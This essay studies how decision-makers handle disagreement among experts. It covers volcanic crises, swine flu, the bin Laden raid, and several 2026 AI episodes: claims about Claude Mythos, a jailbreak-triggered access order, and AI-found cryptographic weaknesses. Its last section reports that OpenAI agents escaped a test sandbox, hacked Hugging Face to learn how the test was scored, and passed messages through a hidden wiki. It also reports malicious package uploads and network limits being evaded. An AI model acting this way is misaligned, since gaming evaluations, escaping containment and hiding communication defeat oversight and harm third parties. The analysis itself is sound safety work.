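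Other differences between the islands may explain part of the contrast. On Montserrat, everyone could see the lava from late 1995, so scientists no longer had to argue over whether magma was rising. They also had better instruments and remembered the quarrel on Guadeloupe. Much of the praise for elicitation comes from people who use it. Willy Aspinall, for example, helped introduce it on Montserrat and co-wrote the Guadeloupe reconstruction. The comparison is good evidence that elicitation can keep a dispute orderly, but not that it saved lives.

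### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, a young soldier died of flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests found a virus that resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. The virus had infected perhaps several hundred recruits, but only about a dozen others had become seriously ill. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reconstructed what happened next in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study commissioned by the US health secretary.

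Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs and had to start in spring to have enough by autumn. In mid-March, David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population, at a cost of about $135 million. President Ford met a group of experts on 24 March, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the programme. He then offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts, but nobody came forward, and he announced the programme that day.

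Nobody had asked the experts how likely a pandemic was. Neustadt and Fineberg later found that their private estimates ranged from about 2 to 20 per cent. The experts agreed on what to do, but some thought the danger ten times as likely as others did. The warning had also become stronger as it moved up the government. Specialists considered a pandemic possible, but the health secretary wrote in a note to the White House that there was evidence a major epidemic would come.

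Vague words can also make a plan sound more promising than it is. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that in 1961 America's military chiefs privately gave the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30 per cent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were favourable. The researchers also examined 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that rounding the probabilities to match common verbal categories consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

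Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee, had doubts about giving the vaccine to everyone and suggested making it but storing it until there were more signs of the disease. He also asked his colleagues what new evidence, such as on the virus's spread or severity, would make them change the plan. They did not work out an answer, and the question did not reach Ford.

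The serious objection to storing the vaccine was that it might reach many people too late if an outbreak came first. Flu spreads quickly, distributing the vaccine would take weeks, and each person would need about two more weeks to develop protection. But the government only had to order the vaccine in March to keep its options open, and it could decide in late summer whether to start injecting people. Ordering the vaccine made sense whether the chance of a pandemic was 2 or 20 per cent, because a pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands. The wide range mattered more for the later decision, because an injection cannot be undone.

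Some evidence arrived in time to change the plan. Winter in the southern hemisphere passed without a swine flu outbreak, and Sabin came to favour storing the vaccine. The government still began vaccinating people on 1 October. The pandemic never came, and on 16 December officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Later studies estimated about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

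Neustadt and Fineberg criticise officials for deciding more in March than they had to and for making no plans to reconsider. Answering Alexander's question would have helped with both problems. Officials could have agreed, for instance, to store the vaccine if no other country reported an outbreak by the end of August.

### Abbottabad, 2011

In early 2011, American intelligence agencies suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama had to decide whether to attack it or wait for better evidence. He had no fixed deadline, but the longer the agencies watched the compound, the more likely bin Laden was to notice and leave.

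*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published accounts of the discussions about whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad. In one key meeting, the leader of the CIA team searching for him put the chance at 95 per cent, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60 per cent. Most people said about 80 per cent, but some went as low as 40 or even 30. Accounts differ on who gave which estimate. emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011) quotes a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that several assessments were between 60 and 80 per cent, and that Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, said about 40.

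Obama reportedly complained that the numbers added confusion instead of certainty, and concluded that the odds were about 50/50. He ordered the raid, and on 2 May American special forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama should have acted on a single pooled estimate. Someone who cannot tell which of two estimates is right has no reason to give the lower one extra weight. Estimates of 40 and 80 per cent therefore average to 60 per cent, or 67 if the higher one seems twice as credible. Someone who found estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent equally credible should use their mean, 69 per cent.

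They also warn against lowering a probability out of caution. A failed raid could kill people and damage relations with Pakistan, but those harms should be counted when setting the decision threshold. Lowering the probability as well would count them twice.

Whether Obama made this mistake is less clear. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an online essay, argues that he accepted having to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, rather than concluding that the odds were 50/50. His later description partly supports this reading. In an interview that WUSF (2014) broadcast in part, he called it "a 55-45 situation" and explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. In any case, a higher figure would probably not have changed his decision, because he ordered the raid while describing the odds as roughly even.

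Someone still had to find out why the estimates differed before averaging them. The lowest came from a "red team", a group told to question the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would give it less weight. Leaving it out raises the mean to 78 per cent. The CIA team leader may also have been too confident after working on the search for so long, or may have chosen a high number to encourage the president to act.

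Averaging experts' estimates can be badly misleading if the experts have different information. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent probability that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and moves to 30 per cent. The other learns that its air force is holding unannounced exercises and moves to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, the combined probability is about 84 per cent.

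That problem probably did not arise with bin Laden. Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that their estimates differed because of their past experience. He had worked on the mistaken claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. Sharing more documents would therefore not have brought the estimates closer together, and the president could reasonably average them, though he could know this only because someone had asked why they differed.

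Friedman and Zeckhauser also want analysts to state how far their estimate might move if the decision-maker waits, which they call the estimate's responsiveness. They describe three hypothetical situations in which the current estimate is 70 per cent but the estimate a month later could be quite different. The last column below adds the value of waiting to a decision-maker who would order the raid at 55 per cent or more. It uses a scale on which a raid that finds bin Laden is worth 100 units more than one that does not, and it leaves out the risk that he escapes in the meantime.

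| What analysts expect in a month | Possible estimates and their chances | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Little new information | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0 |
| Modest new evidence | 0% (5% chance), 50% (20%), 80% (75%) | 3.75 |
| Possibly a definite answer | 0% (15% chance), 70% (50%), 100% (35%) | 8.25 |

Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that by April 2011 the agencies may have exhausted almost every way of learning more about the compound. If so, any estimate they could still have reached would have favoured the raid. Waiting would have had no benefit, which was a good reason to act despite the disagreement.

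The president would receive only one pooled estimate and one statement of responsiveness. This is clearer than a list of unexplained numbers, but it relies on the analysts to judge each other's credibility fairly. A short note explaining the highest and lowest estimates would let the president check that judgement.

### What a check could have settled

The officials on Montserrat had the best arrangement, because they received the scientists' estimates and an explanation of where the scientists disagreed. The prefect of Guadeloupe heard about scientists' disagreement through too many channels, and Ford heard almost nothing about the disagreement among his own experts. Obama heard the numbers but found them hard to interpret. Even a good summary helps most when it leads someone to check the disputed point.

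| Case | Disputed question | Possible check | When the answer came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guadeloupe | Was fresh magma rising? | A second laboratory's analysis of the ash | Five weeks after the evacuation |
| Montserrat | How likely was a large explosion? | Continued monitoring, but no single test | Never fully |
| Swine flu | Would the virus spread beyond Fort Dix? | Surveillance during the southern winter | Before vaccination began |
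| Abbottabad | Was bin Laden in the compound? | Few options left | During the raid |

Officials in the swine flu programme missed the clearest opportunity, since evidence arrived before the irreversible step and they had no plan for using it. On Guadeloupe, the prefect sensibly evacuated first, but he could have sent ash to a second laboratory the same day. The Abbottabad raid shows that disagreement is sometimes a poor reason to wait, because no available check is likely to resolve it in time.

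### Judging decisions by their outcomes

Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against judging decisions by their outcomes. A good decision fits the available information and the decision-maker's goals, but it can still end badly. People tend to remember the bin Laden raid as a good decision and the evacuation of Guadeloupe as a bad one. If the chance that bin Laden was in the compound was 69 per cent, similar raids would fail about three times in ten. If the chance of a magmatic eruption on Guadeloupe was 40 per cent, similar evacuations would look unnecessary six times in ten.

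Outcomes provide some evidence about the forecasts. If the prefect of Guadeloupe meant that a major eruption was 99.99 per cent likely, the lack of one is strong evidence against that claim. But it is only weak evidence about whether 12.5 or 40 per cent was the better estimate. An estimate of 12.5 per cent implies an 87.5 per cent chance of no major eruption, and an estimate of 40 per cent implies a 60 per cent chance, so the outcome was less than one and a half times as likely under the first as under the second. It would take many similar cases to tell such forecasters apart.

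It would be fairer to judge decision-makers by what they knew, which losses they considered, and whether they had a plan for changing course. By that standard, Ford's programme was poorly designed, even though a pandemic could have made it look wise. Judging this way is much easier if officials record the estimates and their reasons before anyone knows the outcome.

### How AI emergencies differ

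Volcanologists can measure earthquakes and gases whether or not anyone has a theory about them, and flu specialists can test blood for signs of infection. AI developers have logs and test results, but they may learn little from these about an ability that nobody thought to test for. Monitoring a volcano doesn't change how it behaves, but some AI models can recognise a test and might behave differently during it. In that respect, an AI emergency is closer to the search for bin Laden, who might have changed his behaviour if he had noticed the surveillance.

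The experts in these cases also had longer experience to draw on than AI experts may have. Geologists had studied many lava domes, and doctors could look back at the flu pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. Experts still disagreed, and past experience sometimes misled them, as Morell's memory of Iraq might have done, but it at least gave them a range of outcomes to consider. A new AI ability may have no close precedent, so experts have even less reason to trust a narrow range of outcomes.

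None of these experts worked for the maker of the hazard. They had other interests, such as their reputations or their agencies' success, but no company stood to lose sales if scientists declared La Soufrière dangerous. In an AI emergency, many of the best-informed experts work for the company that built the system. A government would therefore have more reason than the prefect did to get a second laboratory's opinion at once, and the company would have to give that laboratory access to the system.

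AI incidents are easier to investigate than volcanic eruptions in one respect, because a laboratory can safely run the same model again in an isolated environment and change one condition at a time. If experts disagree about whether an AI agent needed a stolen password to break into a network, testers can repeat the attempt without one and may have an answer by the next day.

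## A capability surprise: Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its skill at attacking software. Only selected companies and government bodies could use the model, so other testers could not rerun it, and most of the experts who argued about it that month had never tried it.

### The first week

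To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in the software, then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills. In the announcement, which Newport quotes at length in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

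Anthropic gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that would use it to find and repair flaws in widely used software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. The limit on access was easy to reverse and gave defenders a head start on attackers, but it meant few outsiders could check whether the model was as capable as Anthropic claimed.

Some people took the claims at face value. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign" and feared that any criminal or small country could soon hack major infrastructure. US financial officials met the heads of banks to discuss the risk. In that first week, nearly all the public evidence came from Anthropic.

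### Alarm, publicity and cheaper models

Several former senior officials saw a serious and growing threat. Jen Easterly, former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and Rob Joyce, who had worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), contributed to a report by three security organisations. The report warned that attackers using AI would probably soon overwhelm organisations. CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* summarises its reasoning. AI was making exploits cheaper and shortening the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack, while large organisations still needed time to install patches. This argument is about a trend, so it could be right even if Mythos Preview was only slightly better than earlier models.

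Newport, a computer scientist, thought the announcement was mostly publicity. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 had already exploited 87 per cent of the flaws researchers showed it, and Anthropic had used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find more than 500 previously unknown flaws. On one well-known test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 83.1, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. However, the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent. Newport also cited Philo Groves, who had pointed out that the model's much-publicised attack on the Firefox browser worked only with some common security features switched off.

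Others argued that cheaper models could do much of the same work. Stanislav Fort, of the security start-up AISLE, tested eight existing models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier also concluded that nobody needed Mythos to find the flaws it had found.

A reader's comment below Newport's essay quotes an important qualification from AISLE's own report. AISLE gave the small models the faulty code directly, often with hints, whereas a system working alone has to search an entire program. The reader also points out that the head of Hugging Face, whom Newport cited as a separate witness, was describing AISLE's experiment. If so, the two sources provide only one confirmation, which is why Goldman's condition on independence matters.

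| Who | View in April | Had tested Mythos Preview? | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A leap in finding and exploiting flaws | Yes | Sells the model |
| Contributors to the joint report | Attackers will outpace repairs | Argued mainly from trends | Some run security companies |
| AISLE | Small models can do much of this | No, it tested other models | Builds its own system for finding flaws |
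| Newport | Mostly publicity | No | None obvious |

These views conflict less than they seem to, because AISLE's results and the officials' warning both support faster repairs. If cheap models can find the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview protects people less than Anthropic hoped, and defenders need to hurry because criminals already have the tools. A bank could have started repairing flaws faster in April without knowing who was right about Mythos.

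### What the tests changed

In mid-April the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had access to the model and no product to sell, published the first detailed independent results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, each of which involved breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A year earlier, no model could complete any task at that level.

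The institute also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. But these results are hard to reconcile with Newport's suggestion that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few tests.

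They did not support Friedman's fear either. The testers had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The argument continued because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable on many tests, and its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, explained much of the confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while Glasswing members received a much stronger version in April. Mythos and GPT-5.5 also both scored near the maximum on many of the tests, which were too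 easy to show a difference between them.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 per cent interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). New and harder tests accounted for much of the difference. The April version also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, although the institute had reported in its first evaluation that Mythos Preview could not complete it.

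The advance in finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite human researchers. In curl, a heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and other AI tools had already searched it, so there may have been little left to find.

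Epoch AI suspects that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. This could still be important, because people have to check whatever an AI reports.

So the two sides had partly been discussing different versions of the model and different skills. In April, someone could have asked each expert which skill they meant. The difference between versions was harder to notice because outsiders didn't yet know how much it mattered.

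A direct test of flaw-finding would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same unfamiliar program and the same budget, with no hints. The value of the result depends on whose decision it could change. A bank that will speed up its repairs either way gains little from it. The test would have been more useful to Anthropic, which had to decide how long to withhold the model, because withholding it achieves less if attackers already have something just as good.

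### The access order of 12 June

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Fable 5's safeguards blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a limited group.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably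 check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release a new model. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but anyone with the demonstration could have checked its claim about other models.

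The public later learned more about the jailbreak. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about how to conduct a cyberattack. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder sits on Amazon's board. Finding a known flaw and helping someone attack are different skills, and the dispute may again have confused them. Epoch AI had found a clear lead only in exploits. If the demonstration showed only flaw-finding, it was weak evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

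The government did not publish its order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes a 2018 export-control law as the most likely legal basis and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

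Many security professionals opposed the order. Two days after it was issued, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift it. They wrote that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies were losing time they needed to prepare for AI attacks. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, saw no need for a restriction yet but thought future models might justify one. Many of these people wanted to use the models themselves. This gave them a reason to play down the risk, but also first-hand knowledge of what the shutdown would disrupt.

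Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February over military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a weapon until the government believed it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Gary Marcus, who had collected sceptical assessments of Mythos in April, thought the order made little sense.

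On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day, almost 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company's commitments under the settlement include giving federal authorities new models to test before release and helping to develop a common scale for jailbreak severity. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the parties disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

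### Narrower and shorter measures

The government could have let approved organisations keep their access from the first day. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, so a list of users already existed, and the government accepted a similar arrangement two weeks later. It also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A similar limit on Mythos would have let many defenders keep using it.

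A technical fix was also possible. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passed blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how the filter works. It may have taken days to build, but in the meantime Anthropic could perhaps have sent every request that looked related to cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. This would have annoyed many programmers, and even the finished filter led to complaints about blocked coding tasks and basic biology questions, but most other users would have kept their access.

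A filter for one technique does not stop the next one, so the government could reasonably have wanted more time. A three-day suspension would have been enough to test the technique on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. If all three gave the same help, suspending only Anthropic's models would have protected almost nobody. If Fable 5 gave much more help, the government would have had a reason to extend the suspension and evidence to show Anthropic's customers.

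The order's focus on nationality was also a poor match for the stated risk, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak while a British engineer repairing a hospital's software lost access.

The government has a partial defense. It may have had secret intelligence, and it apparently tried a milder approach first, since Bove cites a Politico report that it asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and met resistance. It also reversed the order within three weeks. On the public evidence, though, restricting access to approved users while running a short comparison would have addressed the stated concern with much less disruption. The government announced no end date for the order and no test for lifting it, so customers could not tell whether to wait or switch to another supplier.

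### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December, the experts who knew the most could not speak freely. The dispute concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described new attacks, found by AI, on two algorithms. Neither attack threatened systems in use, but one significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders can easily check a full attack like this one by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. Attacks that only make code-breaking somewhat faster are harder to check.

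On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new "post-quantum" algorithms, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers found the attack interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

Two days later, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported a different set of discoveries, which affected some cryptography already in use. The agencies' messages seemed to conflict. In a joint statement, they said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The messages are compatible if the attack is still too expensive for most attackers, but the agencies did not say whether it is or name the affected algorithms.

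Outside experts tried to work out the rest. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the NSA's list of methods to find and replace included common 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, but left out RSA, another widely used system. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that those curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. A more ordinary explanation is that the NSA's current rules do not approve any of the listed methods for the most sensitive government systems. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance did not describe the methods as broken.

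Other readings appeared within two days. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He then retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one common curve was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Joyce thought people were reading too much into the advice, and his view is more persuasive because he had helped write April's warning about AI attackers.

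Most academic cryptographers stayed silent. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explains why their silence did not show that they agreed. Those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret, and risked losing access to information about the most important event in their field if they spoke. Everyone else had nothing to check. Cryptographers would have been just as quiet about a devastating attack as about a minor one, so their silence was almost no evidence of how serious the attack was.

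Rumours spread online, people feared that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies coordinated their statements on 5 December to calm these fears.

That day Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the new US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies still did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

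Outsiders had no method to examine, so they had to judge the claim by who supported it. Two rival laboratories had reached their findings separately, which is much stronger evidence than a claim from one laboratory. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weakness. If they did, each discovery confirms the other; otherwise, someone else still has to check each one.

The best public confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not explain how the centre had checked it, so the confirmation may not be fully independent. It is still useful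 evidence, because the centre has staff who can judge such work and would lose credibility if the discovery proved false.

As further evidence, both companies moved up their systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. A publicity campaign would not require such an expensive change. The new schedule shows that they take the weaknesses seriously, but not how soon anyone could exploit them. The companies also had an interest in how people saw their research. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that the statement argued against proposals to stop American AI companies from doing this kind of work.

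The companies could have offered stronger proof without publishing their methods. Outsiders could create new keys and challenge the companies to break them, though this would reveal which algorithm is weak and would work only if the attack is already practical to run. Or a few outside cryptographers could examine the work in secret and publish only an agreed verdict on its severity. Anthropic had shown its November research to a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it, so such a review was plausible.

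The experts who spoke largely agreed on moving to post-quantum cryptography but disagreed about how fast. The British centre kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems, while Valsorda wanted to replace 256-bit curves as soon as possible. Soghoian warned that a rushed change would be expensive and could take important systems down. An organisation could begin by listing where it uses the older algorithms, then protect data that must stay secret for years, since spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. Those steps make sense on either timetable. Replacing everything within weeks would be worth the risk of outages only if the attack were already practical, and nobody outside the small group with access to the findings could check that.

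## An incident: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The argument over Claude Mythos was mostly about what people might do with a model. In July 2026, experts had to interpret harm that AI agents had already caused without being told to. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find out how to cheat on the test.

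### From July to October

Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how an autonomous AI system had attacked it over a weekend, using a model the company could not identify. The intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts and informed law enforcement.

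On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were behind the attack. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable internal model. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure how well they could hack. A week later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

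OpenAI also let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

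More episodes came to light in September:

| Disclosed | What the agents did | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Used an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and cheat on tests | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it |
| 11 September | Uploaded hundreds of malicious packages in May to RubyGems, a service that distributes software | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it |
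| 25 September | Went beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer | OpenAI |
| 25 September | Got round the network limits of a training environment on 20 September | OpenAI |

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses.

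### Poor precautions or a problem that will grow

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how the two main communities of experts reacted. Cybersecurity practitioners mostly blamed AI companies for neglecting basic precautions and saw no new milestone in hacking. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, or making an AI system behave as its developers intend. They expected such failures to become more common and more damaging as agents grow more capable and learn to reason covertly.

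Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, took the first view. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), he says that the agents did not invent a wholly new way of hacking and that letting them get so far was "probably slightly reckless". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no internet connection. She told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that the software environments AI companies use to isolate their tests are notoriously insecure.

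Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more worried about what comes next. He asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain this one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find holes in the new defences. Her personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last.

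The two communities overlap. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security start-up, thought OpenAI should probably have disconnected the test from the outside world, but he expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety. Hobbhahn insisted that a company that builds an AI must be able to contain it.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented this break-in. But they think those methods won't be enough for future agents without much more investment in "control", meaning technical limits on agents and monitoring of what they do. They expect extra money to do more good if spent on control than on alignment research. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

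Both authors are known for treating AI as a normal technology whose effects will arrive gradually, and they admit three misjudgments. They paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models, as opposed to releasing them. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI abilities develop, so the speed of progress in hacking surprised them. These admissions give their essay some credibility, since two of the three support their critics' views.

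They still think the incidents support their view that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is far from causing serious harm. The RubyGems attack only partly supports this. The RubyGems security team noticed it within about a day, but four months passed before outside researchers publicly traced it to OpenAI's agents.

### What the investigations settled

The two readings mixed questions of fact with questions about a definition, forecasts and blame. The factual questions were the easiest to settle because OpenAI had records of what its agents had done.

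| Question | What people knew or believed in July | What they knew by October | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked? | At first, an unknown AI system | OpenAI's models | OpenAI's security investigation |
| How many agents took part? | One or two | About 700 | Messages and transcripts |
| What were they looking for? | Answers to the test | Mainly clues to how the test was scored | The agents' written reasoning |
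| When did the warning signs begin? | Unknown outside OpenAI | May | OpenAI's records |
| Was it an isolated case? | OpenAI had found nothing else as serious | Several other episodes, apparently less serious | Outside researchers and OpenAI |

The earlier belief about the number of agents comes from the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In July, an expert who pictured a single persistent program and another who pictured a large group of agents would have drawn different lessons, and neither could have known which picture was right.

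Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, says it was unclear whether attempts to steal access keys in that attack had succeeded, and asks how many other incidents remain undiscovered. The research organisation Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late September.

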